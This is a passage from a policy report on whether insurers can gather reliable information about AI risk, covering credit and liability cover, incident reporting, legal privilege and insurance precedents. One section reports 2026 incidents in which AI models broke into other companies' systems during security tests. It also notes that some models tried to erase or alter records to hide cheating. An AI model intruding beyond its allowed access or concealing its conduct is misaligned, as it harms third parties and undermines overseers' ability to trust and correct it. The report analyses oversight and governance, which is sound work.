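| Whom the insurer assesses | The buyer, which is not its client | The deployer, which is its client, and sometimes its AI tool | The developer, which is its client |
| What the insurer asks for | Published and management accounts, overdue invoices | Often nothing specific to AI; specialists ask about governance or test the tool | Not public |
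| How current the information is | Management accounts may be weeks or months old; sellers report overdue invoices during the policy | Mostly from the date of application; at least quarterly tests under AIUC-1 | Not public |
| Who verifies it | The insurer, partly from other policyholders' reports | Munich Re and Armilla do their own evaluations; AIUC-1 uses an outside auditor; often nobody checks questionnaires | No known outside check for an insurer |
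| What refusal costs | Suppliers' credit | Cover, and perhaps customers that require it | Cover that a rich developer can replace with its own money |

The supplier route is missing from the table because it is ordinary trade credit insurance with an unusually large buyer.

Specialist AI insurers do some checking of their own. Munich Re evaluates the tool itself, which gives it more direct evidence than a set of unaudited accounts would. Unlike trade credit insurers, though, AI insurers mostly don't investigate companies that aren't their clients. The deployer answers questions about itself, but the developer, which knows the most about the model, usually doesn't have to answer any.

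### Whether deployers have suppliers' leverage

A deployer's insurer could try to pressure the developer by refusing to cover businesses that use the developer's model. This threat is much weaker than the one Euler Hermes could make. A buyer depends on its suppliers for goods and credit, so it suffers quickly when they lose their cover. The developer, by contrast, is the deployer's supplier. It would lose some sales, while the deployer would lose a model on which it may have built its whole product.

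Suppose an insurer covers 300 small deployers of the same model, and each pays the developer £75,000 (about $100,000) a year. If the developer refuses to show the insurer its test results and all 300 stop using the model, the developer loses about $30 million a year. Anthropic took in about that much revenue every four hours in the third quarter of 2026.

An insurer may not be able to carry out a threat to turn away deployers whose model developers withhold information. Only a few companies supply the leading models, so doing this might leave the insurer with few deployers to cover. This concentration is also the insurer's best reason to want the information. CSIS compares a widely used model's risk of failure to the risk of a pandemic.

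Developers' contracts weaken the insurer further by capping what the developer has to pay. If the software firm's contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees, as is common for software, the firm can recover at most £75,000 from the developer, even if a flaw in the model spoiled the vaccines. After paying £2 million, the insurer takes over the firm's right to sue, so it gets back less than 4% of its money. If the same flaw led to £2 million claims from 300 deployers, the insurer would pay £600 million and recover at most £22.5 million. The developer would bear little of the loss, so it would have little reason to help the insurer prevent it. The warehouse's owner, who never signed the contract, might be able to sue the developer directly, but would have to show that the developer was at fault.

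According to CSIS, such caps push risk from developers to deployers, and from deployers to consumers. But not every contract has a cap. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. An insurer whose policyholders held such promises could recover far more, and the developer would have more reason to care whether its customers' losses were preventable.

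Customers have won concessions on copyright without any insurer's help. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its AI tools. OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises within months because customers had come to expect them, according to Trout and colleagues. A developer that opened its safety tests to insurers might start the same kind of competition, especially if its customers then paid less for their cover. But a copyright promise costs a developer money only when somebody sues, whereas showing insurers bad test results could drive customers away immediately, so the developers with the worst results would have the most reason not to follow.

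## How incident data reaches insurers and how much of it gets out

An insurer that cannot see a developer's tests can still learn from accidents, because policyholders must report a loss to be paid for it. But they have no reason to report most accidents, and lawyers often keep the details of reported accidents out of insurers' files.

### From the accident to the loss record

Suppose the software firm from the warehouse example sells its agent to 40 warehouses, and over a year the agent switches off the refrigeration once in each. In 31 of them the staff notice in time and nothing spoils. In six, about £10,000 of goods spoil, and the firm pays for them itself because its policy has a £25,000 deductible. One owner wrongly blames an electrician. The other two lose expensive stock and demand compensation. The insurer probably hears about only two of the 40 failures, too few to rule out bad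 luck.

The firm does not have to report the 31 near misses. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, note that a standard American general liability policy requires notice of an accident only when it "may result in a claim".

Many professional and technology policies are "claims-made", which means they cover claims that arrive during the policy year. They usually also let the policyholder give notice of circumstances that may lead to a claim later. If a warehouse owner writes to a firm in November that it is checking its vaccines for damage, and the firm's policy ends in December, the firm should tell its insurer immediately. That policy will then cover a claim that arrives in March, whereas a new insurer would probably refuse to cover a problem the firm already knew about. Firms have less incentive to report minor incidents, because a long list of them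 could raise the next premium.

Once notified, the insurer investigates whether the policy covers the loss and how much the loss is likely to cost. It may never find out why the agent failed, because if the firm is clearly liable, the insurer can settle without knowing whether the fault lay in the model, the firm's instructions to it or the warehouse's wiring. Settlements also often require both sides to keep quiet, so other insurers and other warehouses using the same agent do not learn what the insurer paid.

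Only a short entry remains in the insurer's loss records, perhaps "refrigeration failure, property damage, £1.2 million". The next underwriter won't know which model the agent ran on unless the insurer's form has a field for it. The firm will typically have to show its claims history to any new insurer, but that history will describe the incident in the same few words.

AI exclusions further reduce the information insurers receive, since a firm has little reason to report a loss that its policy doesn't cover. Self-insurance has the same effect, because a developer that can pay for a £20 million accident out of its own cash may never mention it to an insurer.

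### Investigations run through lawyers

American law gives a company two ways to keep records of an investigation out of court. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. Work-product immunity protects material prepared because the company expects a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, but they can protect an investigator's written account of them if a lawyer hired the investigator. A company that shows the account to an outsider may lose the protection.

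For a study of cybersecurity, Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators (who work out how a breach happened), insurers, regulators and others. All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report less than 5% of the time, because the investigators "would have to document all the screw ups". Lawyers had become more cautious since 2020, when a court ordered the bank Capital One to give an investigator's report to customers who were suing it.

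Insurers almost never received written findings, even about breaches they were paying for, and usually got a phone call with the lawyers instead. A broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but refused to let them keep copies or take photographs. One insurer complained that it was hard to get "straight answers to simple questions". After heavy ransomware losses in 2020, an underwriter rebuilt the company's model from personal understanding because there was no real data.

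Insurers helped create this problem. The emergency number on a cyber policy often connects the customer to a law firm, and law firms that depended on insurers for work were especially likely to insist on no report. Insurers also pay for the lawsuits that follow a breach, so a report that helps the other side costs them money. Some insurers feared losing customers if they demanded more. Others would not have known what to do with a report. "Every carrier is dying for data, they just don't know what data they need," one insurer said.

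The legal risk of sharing documents with insurers may be smaller than lawyers suggest. Courts generally let a company share privileged material with its liability insurer because both want to defeat the claim against the company. When the study came out, though, no court had decided whether this applied to cyber insurers. Some lawyers said another reason to withhold documents was that the insurer might use them to deny coverage or raise the premium. A report on the breach at ICS, for instance, could have shown Travelers that the company had given wrong answers on its insurance application.

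The paper acknowledges that these interviews cannot establish how common each practice is. Companies' in-house lawyers also did not take part. But the lawyers who did take part were describing their own conduct, and the insurers' accounts matched theirs. *Lessons Lost*, a companion study by Woods, Böhme and colleagues, also used data on commercial relationships and an online workshop to validate the findings. Practice was also beginning to change. One foreign insurer had refused to pay until it saw the report, and another insurer had drafted a policy that required customers to hand over everything their investigators produced.

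Privilege protects much less of what a company writes before an incident, because courts treat routine security audits as ordinary business. Some lawyers therefore softened the audits. One, faced with a terrible assessment, told the investigators to "just keep this in draft form". AI developers' lawyers have the same reason to soften a red-team report. An insurer that asked for the final version might then get a milder account than the testers would have given.

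Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the confidentiality of breach investigations whether or not a lawyer ran them. In return, companies would have to disclose specific forensic evidence.

### What anaesthetists learned from claims

At least one branch of medicine has learned more about its mistakes from insurers' files. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists started the Closed Claims Project. Anaesthetists went to malpractice insurers' offices, read the files on closed claims, and recorded each case on a standard form that left out names. The files were unusually detailed, with medical records, witness statements, experts' opinions and the sum paid.

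The first 900 or so claims included 14 healthy patients whose hearts had stopped unexpectedly under spinal anaesthesia. A single hospital might see one such case and treat it as a freak event. Caplan and colleagues then examined 1,541 claims in *Adverse Respiratory Events in Anesthesia* (1990). About a third involved breathing problems, and 85% of those patients had died or suffered brain damage. The reviewers thought better monitoring would have prevented nearly three-quarters of these injuries.

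The Society made pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, a standard part of anaesthesia in 1990. It soon added a carbon dioxide check to confirm that a breathing tube is in the right place. The claims supported these changes but weren't the only cause. The Society had adopted its first monitoring standards in 1986, before the project published most of its findings.

It is doubtful that the new monitors explain the later improvement. Cheney and colleagues, in *Trends in Anesthesia-related Death and Brain Damage* (2006), found that the share of claims involving those injuries fell between 1975 and 2000. The fall began before the monitors were common, and the paper concluded that it seemed unrelated to their spread. In a Danish-led randomised trial of more than 20,000 patients, published in 1993, oximeters revealed many more cases of low oxygen but did not significantly reduce complications.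 Because deaths are rare, the trial was too small to rule out an effect on them.

Claims could not have settled the question anyway, because the project had no count of the operations that had gone well. If claims for brain damage fall from 100 to 50, anaesthesia may have become safer, or fewer patients may have sued. The project was much better at identifying hazards than at measuring whether anaesthetists had fixed them.

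### What car insurers publish

Car insurers know how many vehicles they cover, so they can calculate accident rates. The Highway Loss Data Institute has pooled American insurers' data since the 1970s and publishes losses by make and model. Car insurers also funded its sister organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced vehicle design for decades, according to CSIS.

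In 2011 HLDI compared the Volvo XC60, which came with automatic braking at low speeds, with similar cars that lacked it. The Volvo had 27% fewer claims for damage to other people's property and about half as many for injuries to other people. HLDI adjusted for the driver's age, location and other factors, and every XC60 had the system, so the results didn't reflect careful drivers choosing it as an extra. But Volvo buyers may still drive more carefully than buyers of the other cars. Later studies added evidence that automatic braking reduces crashes, including one that used police reports and found that it roughly halved the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle in front.

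In 2016, twenty carmakers promised American regulators and the insurers' safety institute that they would make automatic braking standard by 2022. Insurers' data had helped show that the technology worked, although crash tests and the threat of regulation also pushed carmakers towards it. HLDI also published disappointing results, such as its finding that early lane-departure warnings did not appear to reduce claims.

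### Why cyber insurers did not do the same

For their first two decades, cyber insurers mostly kept their claims data to themselves, because the data gave each insurer an advantage over competitors and legal privilege left few detailed findings to share. The US government brought insurers together in the mid-2010s to discuss an anonymous incident database, but the talks didn't produce one. In 2021 seven large insurers founded a company, CyberAcuView, to pool some of their data. According to CSIS, Schwarcz and Wolff concluded from the history of cyber insurance that regulators should require standardised data on AI incidents instead of waiting for insurers to produce it.

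An insurer can record the exact version of an AI model as easily as the make of a car. But a car stays on the road for many years, while a popular AI model can be obsolete within one. If a liability claim takes three years to close, insurers may learn about the dangers of a model that nobody uses any more. To get the information sooner, they would have to pool reports when policyholders gave notice, before anybody had established what went wrong.

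### Who learned what in 2026

In 2026 four developers disclosed that their models had entered other companies' systems during security tests.

| Developer | When it happened | When the public learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 16 July (the intrusion), 21 July (whose models) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
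| Anthropic, a fourth | January | September | Anthropic |
| Meta | By early August | 5 August | The Information, then Meta |
| Google | May | September | The Wall Street Journal, then Google |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, itself detected an intrusion into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent, but the company could not identify the model behind it. Hugging Face had already told the police and hired forensic specialists when it published the disclosure.

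OpenAI had received two warnings by then. According to its technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test that had triggered it. After another alert on 5 July, they found that an internal system had been seriously compromised and took it offline, but testing resumed two days later. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried that the intruder might have affected its data. A third alert came on 19 July. The next day OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had collected, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) made the incident public a day later.

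That announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed anything. The search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a fourth incident. Anthropic found that one in August, about seven months after it happened, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator.

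Journalists reported the other two companies' incidents before the companies confirmed them. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed its incident after The Information revealed it. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates Meta's statement to 5 August. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's models entered three companies' systems in May, but that Google confirmed this only after a newspaper report in September.

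### Whether insurers would have known sooner

Rosanes reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that Hugging Face has cyber insurance, though neither it nor OpenAI has announced a claim. Cyber policies normally require policyholders to report a breach promptly, so Hugging Face's insurer could have heard about this one before 16 July. The insurer would not have known whose models were responsible, because Hugging Face didn't know either.

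OpenAI's liability insurer would probably have learned of the incident at most a day before the public. In June and early July, OpenAI knew about trouble on its own systems but not about any victim who might sue, so it had nothing it clearly needed to report. It learned of the victim on 20 July and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. Anthropic's insurer might have had six days' warning, from 24 to 30 July, if Anthropic had given notice at once. Policies typically require notice only "as soon as practicable", which may be longer than six days. Google's and Meta's insurers may have had more warning, depending on when those companies discovered what had happened.

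The alerts of 27 June and 5 July would have been the most useful to report, and they would have counted as near misses under a liability policy. A special clause could require the developer to report such alerts within, say, three days. But an insurer probably would not have stopped the tests, since OpenAI's own responders knew far more and decided to continue. OpenAI now accepts that it could have acted sooner on some of the early signals.

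A developer also can't report what it hasn't noticed. If an insurer had asked Anthropic in May whether its models had ever broken into a real company, Anthropic could have truthfully said it knew of no such case. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security told Osmonbekov that she was "taken aback" by how long the developers took to detect such behaviour.

Uncertainty about cover could also affect what companies report. Rosanes points out that many cyber policies require a human attacker or malicious code, and the intrusion at Hugging Face does not clearly meet either condition. A cautious company would notify its insurer anyway, but one that was sure it had no cover might not.

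The same testing company, Irregular, was involved in the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google. If a single insurer had covered Irregular or several of its customers, its one real advantage could have been connecting their reports, as trade credit insurers do when several suppliers report the same late payer. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on 27 July. An insurer that heard this from Irregular might have asked about the company's tests for other developers, and perhaps learned of Google's case well before September.

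The public eventually got much more detail than cyber insurers usually get about breaches they pay for. OpenAI's outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were "retained to assist counsel", which can help a company claim privilege. OpenAI still published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published 91 pages of their own, according to Rosanes. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its records and let its employees share confidential information. In a report that May, METR had already documented 44 incidents of misbehaving agents. The public can therefore learn about near misses without insurers' involvement, at least when developers choose to cooperate.

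### What the law requires developers to report

Legal duties to report AI incidents differ from an insurance policy mainly in what triggers them and who sees the report.

| Duty | What triggers it | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical liability policy | An accident that may lead to a claim | As soon as practicable | The insurer |
| California, since January 2026 | A short list of critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's emergency office, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
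| New York, from January 2027 | A similar list | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Illinois also passed a law in July 2026 that gives leading developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to CSIS.

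California's list might not include any of the 2026 incidents. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to hide cheating, so its lawyers would at least have had to consider whether that counted. From 2027 California will publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports it receives.

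The EU's rules are broader. A voluntary code that accompanies the AI Act gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody is hurt. But the Act regulates models on the European market, and OpenAI says an internal research model was behind most of the intrusion at Hugging Face. It is unclear how far the reporting duty extends to unreleased models.

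The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would exclude the 2026 incidents in the table from its reporting requirement, because they all happened during tests. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report certain events only when they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill's draft dates from 13 July, before anybody outside Hugging Face had heard of the intrusion there. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter calling for disclosure duties specifically for tests of leading models.

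None of these laws sends the reports to insurers. New York's Department of Financial Services also supervises insurance companies, so it could compare what developers report with what insurers assume, if the law and its own rules allowed it.

### The proposed database at NIST

CSIS proposes a national AI incident database at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with a voluntary track and a mandatory one. The idea of a voluntary database also appears in a July 2026 report by 37 people from AIUC, Aon, other insurers, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere. Several of their employers would benefit from free data on losses.

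The voluntary track would copy a system that NASA has run for American aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send in tens of thousands of reports a year, many about near misses. NASA removes the names, and people who report get some protection from punishment. NIST could start something similar without a new law. This track could collect reports of the 31 refrigeration failures that never reached the software firm's insurer.

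The mandatory reporting track would cover severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, which companies might otherwise hide. It would probably need legislation, which could also bar plaintiffs from obtaining a company's reports. Company lawyers would then lose one of their main reasons for keeping the reports vague.

CSIS argues that AI incidents are safer to share than software vulnerabilities, because a criminal gains nothing from learning that a chatbot invented a medical code. This is true of many everyday failures, but a detailed account of the Hugging Face intrusion could help an attacker. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve than in aviation, because there are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a few leading AI developers. A report about an unreleased model that attacked another company would be easy to trace. Anonymous reporting would work better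 for deployers, which are far more numerous.

Insurers would also need to know how much people use each model. Suppose the database shows 50 incidents for one model and 20 for another. If customers gave the first model ten million tasks and the second only one million, the second had four times as many incidents per task. HLDI can make this calculation because insurers know how many cars they cover. For AI models, developers hold most of the usage figures, and an incident database alone would not make developers share them.

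## Whether an interest in solvency produces reliable safety information

Even if an insurer could see a developer's tests, near misses and usage figures, it would study them only as far as it expected to profit from doing so, which depends on which harms would cost it money. An insurer can lose a great deal from a moderately bad accident but little or nothing more from a far worse one.

### Insurers and paid auditors

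The main argument for relying on insurers is that they pay for their mistakes. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Weil (2026) compares insurers with independent verification organisations, private bodies that governments would license to check developers against set safety outcomes. Under most proposals, the developer would choose and pay its own verifier. Weil expects developers to pick lenient ones, much as issuers of securities shopped around for favourable credit ratings before 2008.

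Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. An auditor might earn $500,000 for assessing that risk, whether or not the assessment is right. An insurer that puts the chance at 5% will charge about $5 million a year, plus expenses and profit, to cover losses that average $10 million a year. If it puts the chance at 20%, it will ask for $20 million and lose the client to a rival with a better estimate. The insurer can hire the same experts as the auditor, and it has more reason to want an honest answer from them.

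One of Weil's examples is Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of consumer products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when faulty electrical equipment burned buildings down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, which looks like the conflict of interest Weil complains about. He replies that the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want honest tests. Many victims of an AI accident would not have bought the product, so customers would put less of this pressure on developers.

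*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) similarly argues, about insurance in general, that private insurers are sometimes better than governments at collecting the information that safety standards require.

The argument that an interest in solvency produces reliable safety information assumes that insurers find out when they are wrong. An insurer that underestimates a 10% annual risk has about a 65% chance of paying for at least one such accident within ten years. If it underestimates a 1% annual risk, it has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, while its low prices take business from more careful rivals. Fires and car crashes happen often enough to expose a bad underwriter quickly, but AI disasters may be too rare to do so.

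### Which harms cost an insurer money

Let H be the harm a developer causes in a year, L the limit of its liability policy and A its assets. E[ ] means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and min means the smaller of two amounts.

Society's expected cost = E[H]

Liability insurer's expected cost = E[min(H, L)]

Trade credit insurer's expected cost = chance that the developer defaults × insured debts × share covered

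A trade credit insurer covers the developer's suppliers against nonpayment, so harm costs the insurer money only if it makes the developer default. This happens roughly when the cost of the harm exceeds the developer's assets.

In an invented example, an AI developer has $50 billion of assets and a liability policy with a $300 million limit. It owes its suppliers $200 million, and they have insured 90% of that debt with a credit insurer, so a default would cost the credit insurer $180 million. Three kinds of accident are possible.

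| Harm | Chance per year | Society's expected cost | Liability insurer's expected cost | Credit insurer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | $10 million | $10 million | Nothing |
| $5 billion | 1% | $50 million | $3 million | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | 0.01% | $100 million | $30,000 | $18,000 |
| Total | | $160 million | About $13 million | $18,000 |

The trillion-dollar disaster makes up more than 60% of society's expected cost but only about 0.2% of the liability insurer's. The insurer pays $300 million whether an accident costs $5 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between the two.

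The difference matters most when somebody has to decide which risk to reduce.

| Risk halved | Society saves per year | Liability insurer saves | Credit insurer saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $25 million | $1.5 million | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $50 million | $15,000 | $9,000 |

If $1 million of testing a year could halve any one of these risks, the liability insurer would profit from paying for it in the case of the $100 million accident, and would profit slightly in the case of the $5 billion one. The insurer would lose $985,000 by paying to halve the risk of the trillion-dollar disaster, although society would gain $49 million.

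A bigger policy would help with the $5 billion accident. With a $5 billion limit, halving that risk would save the insurer $25 million, the same amount it would save society. But no insurer could sell a policy big enough for the trillion-dollar disaster. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that even a company with several large policies can insure itself for at most about $20 billion. With a $20 billion limit, halving the risk of the worst disaster would save the insurer $1 million, or 2% of what it would save society.

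The example favors insurance because it assumes the developer is legally liable for all the harm. If courts held the developer liable for only half of the $100 million accidents, the insurer's expected cost for them would fall to $5 million while society's stayed at $10 million. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to Californian policymakers in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, arguing that insurance probably won't work without liability.

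The credit insurer would have little reason to look at safety. If the developer also had a 0.5% chance each year of failing for ordinary business reasons, this would cost the credit insurer an average of $900,000 a year, fifty times as much as the disaster. It would sensibly spend its time on the developer's revenue and debts. Even $18,000 may overstate the disaster's average annual cost, because victims could take years to win damages, and by then the credit insurer could have stopped covering new deliveries. But a developer could also default after a much smaller accident if its customers and lenders deserted it.

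### Developers that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages a court might award, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it. In the example, the developer pays for harm above the $300 million limit until it runs out of assets, so the victims of a trillion-dollar disaster would get only about $50 billion. Halving the risk is worth $50 million a year to society but only $2.5 million to the developer. An essay in Noema points out that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the developer and exceed what any plausible insurance policy would cover.

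Insurance is a standard remedy for this problem. Through yearly premiums, a developer pays in advance for harm it could not pay for afterwards. If the insurer charges careful developers less, they have a reason to try to prevent even accidents that would bankrupt them. A developer that could not pay for the harm would not choose to buy this cover, since it would be paying to protect other people, so governments usually have to require it. Trout cites research on oil drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can reduce harm by companies that would otherwise not pay for it.

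It is less clear that the leading AI developers need this remedy. Trout asked which of them could pay an unexpected $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, but in mid-2025 it seemed plausible that such a bill would bankrupt many start-ups. Trout thought Anthropic might be an exception, because it could probably raise more money from investors. With $131 billion on hand, Anthropic would no longer need to. Trout concluded that other problems, such as the race for customers, do more to make developers careless. This surprised him, because his *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) had treated developers' inability to pay damages as the main problem.

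The $20 billion test cannot settle the matter for larger disasters. Every developer is judgment-proof against a trillion-dollar loss, and so is every insurer.

### How an insurer can stay solvent without learning more

An insurer can exclude a danger from its policy instead of studying it. Trout thinks developers' existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Some of the worst harms an AI model could cause would fall under those exclusions. In the example, excluding the trillion-dollar disaster would cut the liability insurer's financial interest in it from $30,000 a year to zero.

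An insurer can also charge more for uncertainty. Insurers told Trout they might cover catastrophic AI risks up to a few hundred million dollars for about 6% to 10% of the limit each year. On a $300 million limit, that is $18 million to $30 million, well above the $13 million the whole policy would cost the insurer in the example. Weil thinks a high price for uncertainty is useful because a developer can lower it by opening its models to inspection. But this works only if the insurer examines what the developer shows it and then cuts the price. An insurer making a good profit without that information may be slow to do so.

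Competition would tend to lower that profit, but it also discourages intrusive questions. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that many cyber insurers still use questionnaires instead of more accurate assessments because they don't want to upset their clients. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to face similar pressure from brokers and clients. A developer choosing between an insurer that requires two months' access to its models and one that requires only a form may well choose the second, even at a somewhat higher price.

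Yearly policies make expensive investigations harder to justify. Suppose an insurer spends $2 million helping a developer fix its security, which reduces expected claims by $1.5 million a year. The insurer gains if the developer stays for two years, but after the first year, a rival that spent nothing can offer the now safer developer a lower premium. Weil sees an advantage in yearly policies, since the insurer can raise the price as the developer's activities change and reassess the risk after a major training run. Regular renewals also give the insurer more chances to ask questions.

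Individual underwriters may think in even shorter periods. Trout cites the worry that they will underprice risks whose claims come years later, because doing so brings in business now and leaves the losses to their successors.

The insurer's regulator might not object to any of this. In the example, an insurer that has set aside $300 million for the policy can pay the most it could owe. The regulator can conclude that the insurer is solvent without knowing whether the model is safe.

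Solvency rules can still make insurers study a danger. European rules require life insurers to hold capital against pandemics. Life insurers routinely model pandemics, and they came through COVID-19 fairly well. But they only had to estimate how many of their policyholders might die, not work out how to prevent a pandemic.

### When one flaw causes many claims

Insurers rely on only a few of their policyholders making large claims in any given year. Suppose an insurer sells £2 million policies to 300 deployers, each with a 1% chance of a full claim in any year. Expected claims are £6 million a year. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer will face more than ten claims, costing over £20 million, less than once in 3,000 years.

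Now suppose that all 300 use the same model and one flaw in it would cause all the claims. Expected claims are still £6 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £600 million in the other, so it has to hold far more capital.

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect that a single failure could bring AI insurers many claims at once, because most companies rely on models from a few large developers. Cyber insurers already face this risk with Windows and Amazon's cloud services, which have customers across countries and industries. Many have responded by excluding some catastrophes and strictly limiting how much cover they sell.

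An insurer should be keener to examine a model when a flaw in it could affect many policyholders at once. If a £1 million evaluation halved the chance of such a flaw, it would save an insurer covering all 300 deployers £3 million a year. But if 30 insurers covered ten deployers each, the evaluation would save each insurer only £100,000 a year, and none would pay for it alone. They could share the cost, as car insurers do with crash tests. Otherwise, each might prefer to limit how many deployers of one model it covers, which would reduce its own losses without fixing the flaw.

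### What studies of insurers have found

Researchers have argued for years about whether insurers make their policyholders safer. Answering that requires a comparison with having no insurance. Suppose insurance makes a company careless and raises its yearly chance of an accident from 10% to 14%, and the insurer's inspections then reduce it to 11%. The inspections have lowered the risk, but the company is still more likely to have an accident than it was without insurance.

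Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two American law professors, argued in a 2022 review of the evidence that most of what insurers do, including inspections and deductibles, mainly repairs damage that insurance itself does to people's incentives. They say insurers rarely go further because competitors can take over a client whose risks another insurer has paid to reduce, an explanation Trout draws on. They accept that specialised insurers can be quite effective. The review relies on other people's studies of particular kinds of insurance, so it cannot settle what would happen in a new kind.

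Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the business of insuring company directors, and in a 2006 article they called the insurer "the missing monitor". Trout summarizes the article as showing that these insurers often fail to take steps that could meaningfully limit corporate wrongdoing. That is a reason to doubt that they would check an AI developer's public statements against its tests. Interviews are better evidence of what insurers do than of what would have happened if they had done more, and these interviews are now 20 years old.

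Shauhin Talesh found in a 2015 study that insurers covering employers against employees' discrimination claims mostly coached them on how to avoid lawsuits, and did much less to help them create a fair workplace. A liability insurer that could face a $10 million claim saves the same amount whether its client prevents the accident or makes the victims' case impossible to prove. A fall in claims could mean either, which limits what the insurer's records reveal about safety.

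Schwarcz and Wolff base their pessimism about AI on the history of cyber insurance. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand that market, hoping that insurers would use their claims data to learn which defences worked and then reward customers for adopting them. The market grew, but insurers never managed to do this. They often lack good evidence about which defences work, even in their own claims files. Most still price by revenue and industry, so a company that spends heavily on security may pay much the same as one that doesn't.

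The two scholars expect AI insurers to do no better, since AI systems are harder to assess than ordinary computer networks and change faster. They make exceptions for risks that produce many visible accidents, such as self-driving cars, and for narrow guarantees of a tool's performance. For most other risks, they want governments to require audits, tests and incident reports without waiting for insurers.

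Trout views the same history more favourably. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. He attributes the heavy losses from a later surge in ransomware to the pandemic, when criminals exploited the sudden move to remote work. But if the surge had already begun in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff say, the pandemic can be only part of the explanation.

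The two sides disagree less than it seems, since both accept that crude pricing can keep cyber insurers solvent. Trout also notes that these insurers owe some of their profit to exclusions and low coverage limits for catastrophes. Cyber insurance is therefore good evidence that insurers with a strong interest in solvency can stay solvent without finding out how secure their customers are.

### Where insurers have done better

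Nuclear insurance is one of Trout's best cases. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and charges more to insure those it thinks riskier. Its site ratings correlate with reports by the government's safety regulator and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private.

Nuclear insurers may also have judged the overall danger better than the government did. A 1981 study calculated that their premiums implied serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report in 1975 had estimated once in 20,000 years. With 100 reactors running, the insurers' figure would mean an accident about every four years, compared with every 200 years under the government's. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth.

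Part of the insurers' success in estimating risk may have been hindsight, because the study came out two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Premiums also cover expenses and profit, so the risk they imply is higher than the insurers actually estimated. Insurers were already covering American reactors when the accident happened. Trout thinks it is hard to say how many more accidents there would have been without them, but concedes that the sceptics' argument has some merit.

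There is some evidence about actual harm from pollution, where Trout cites several studies in which insurance seems to have reduced oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. Insurance sometimes made small, frequent pollution worse, or helped only slightly. He attributes the difference partly to insurers putting more effort into large losses. They can wait for data on small losses, but they cannot afford to learn about large ones by paying for them.

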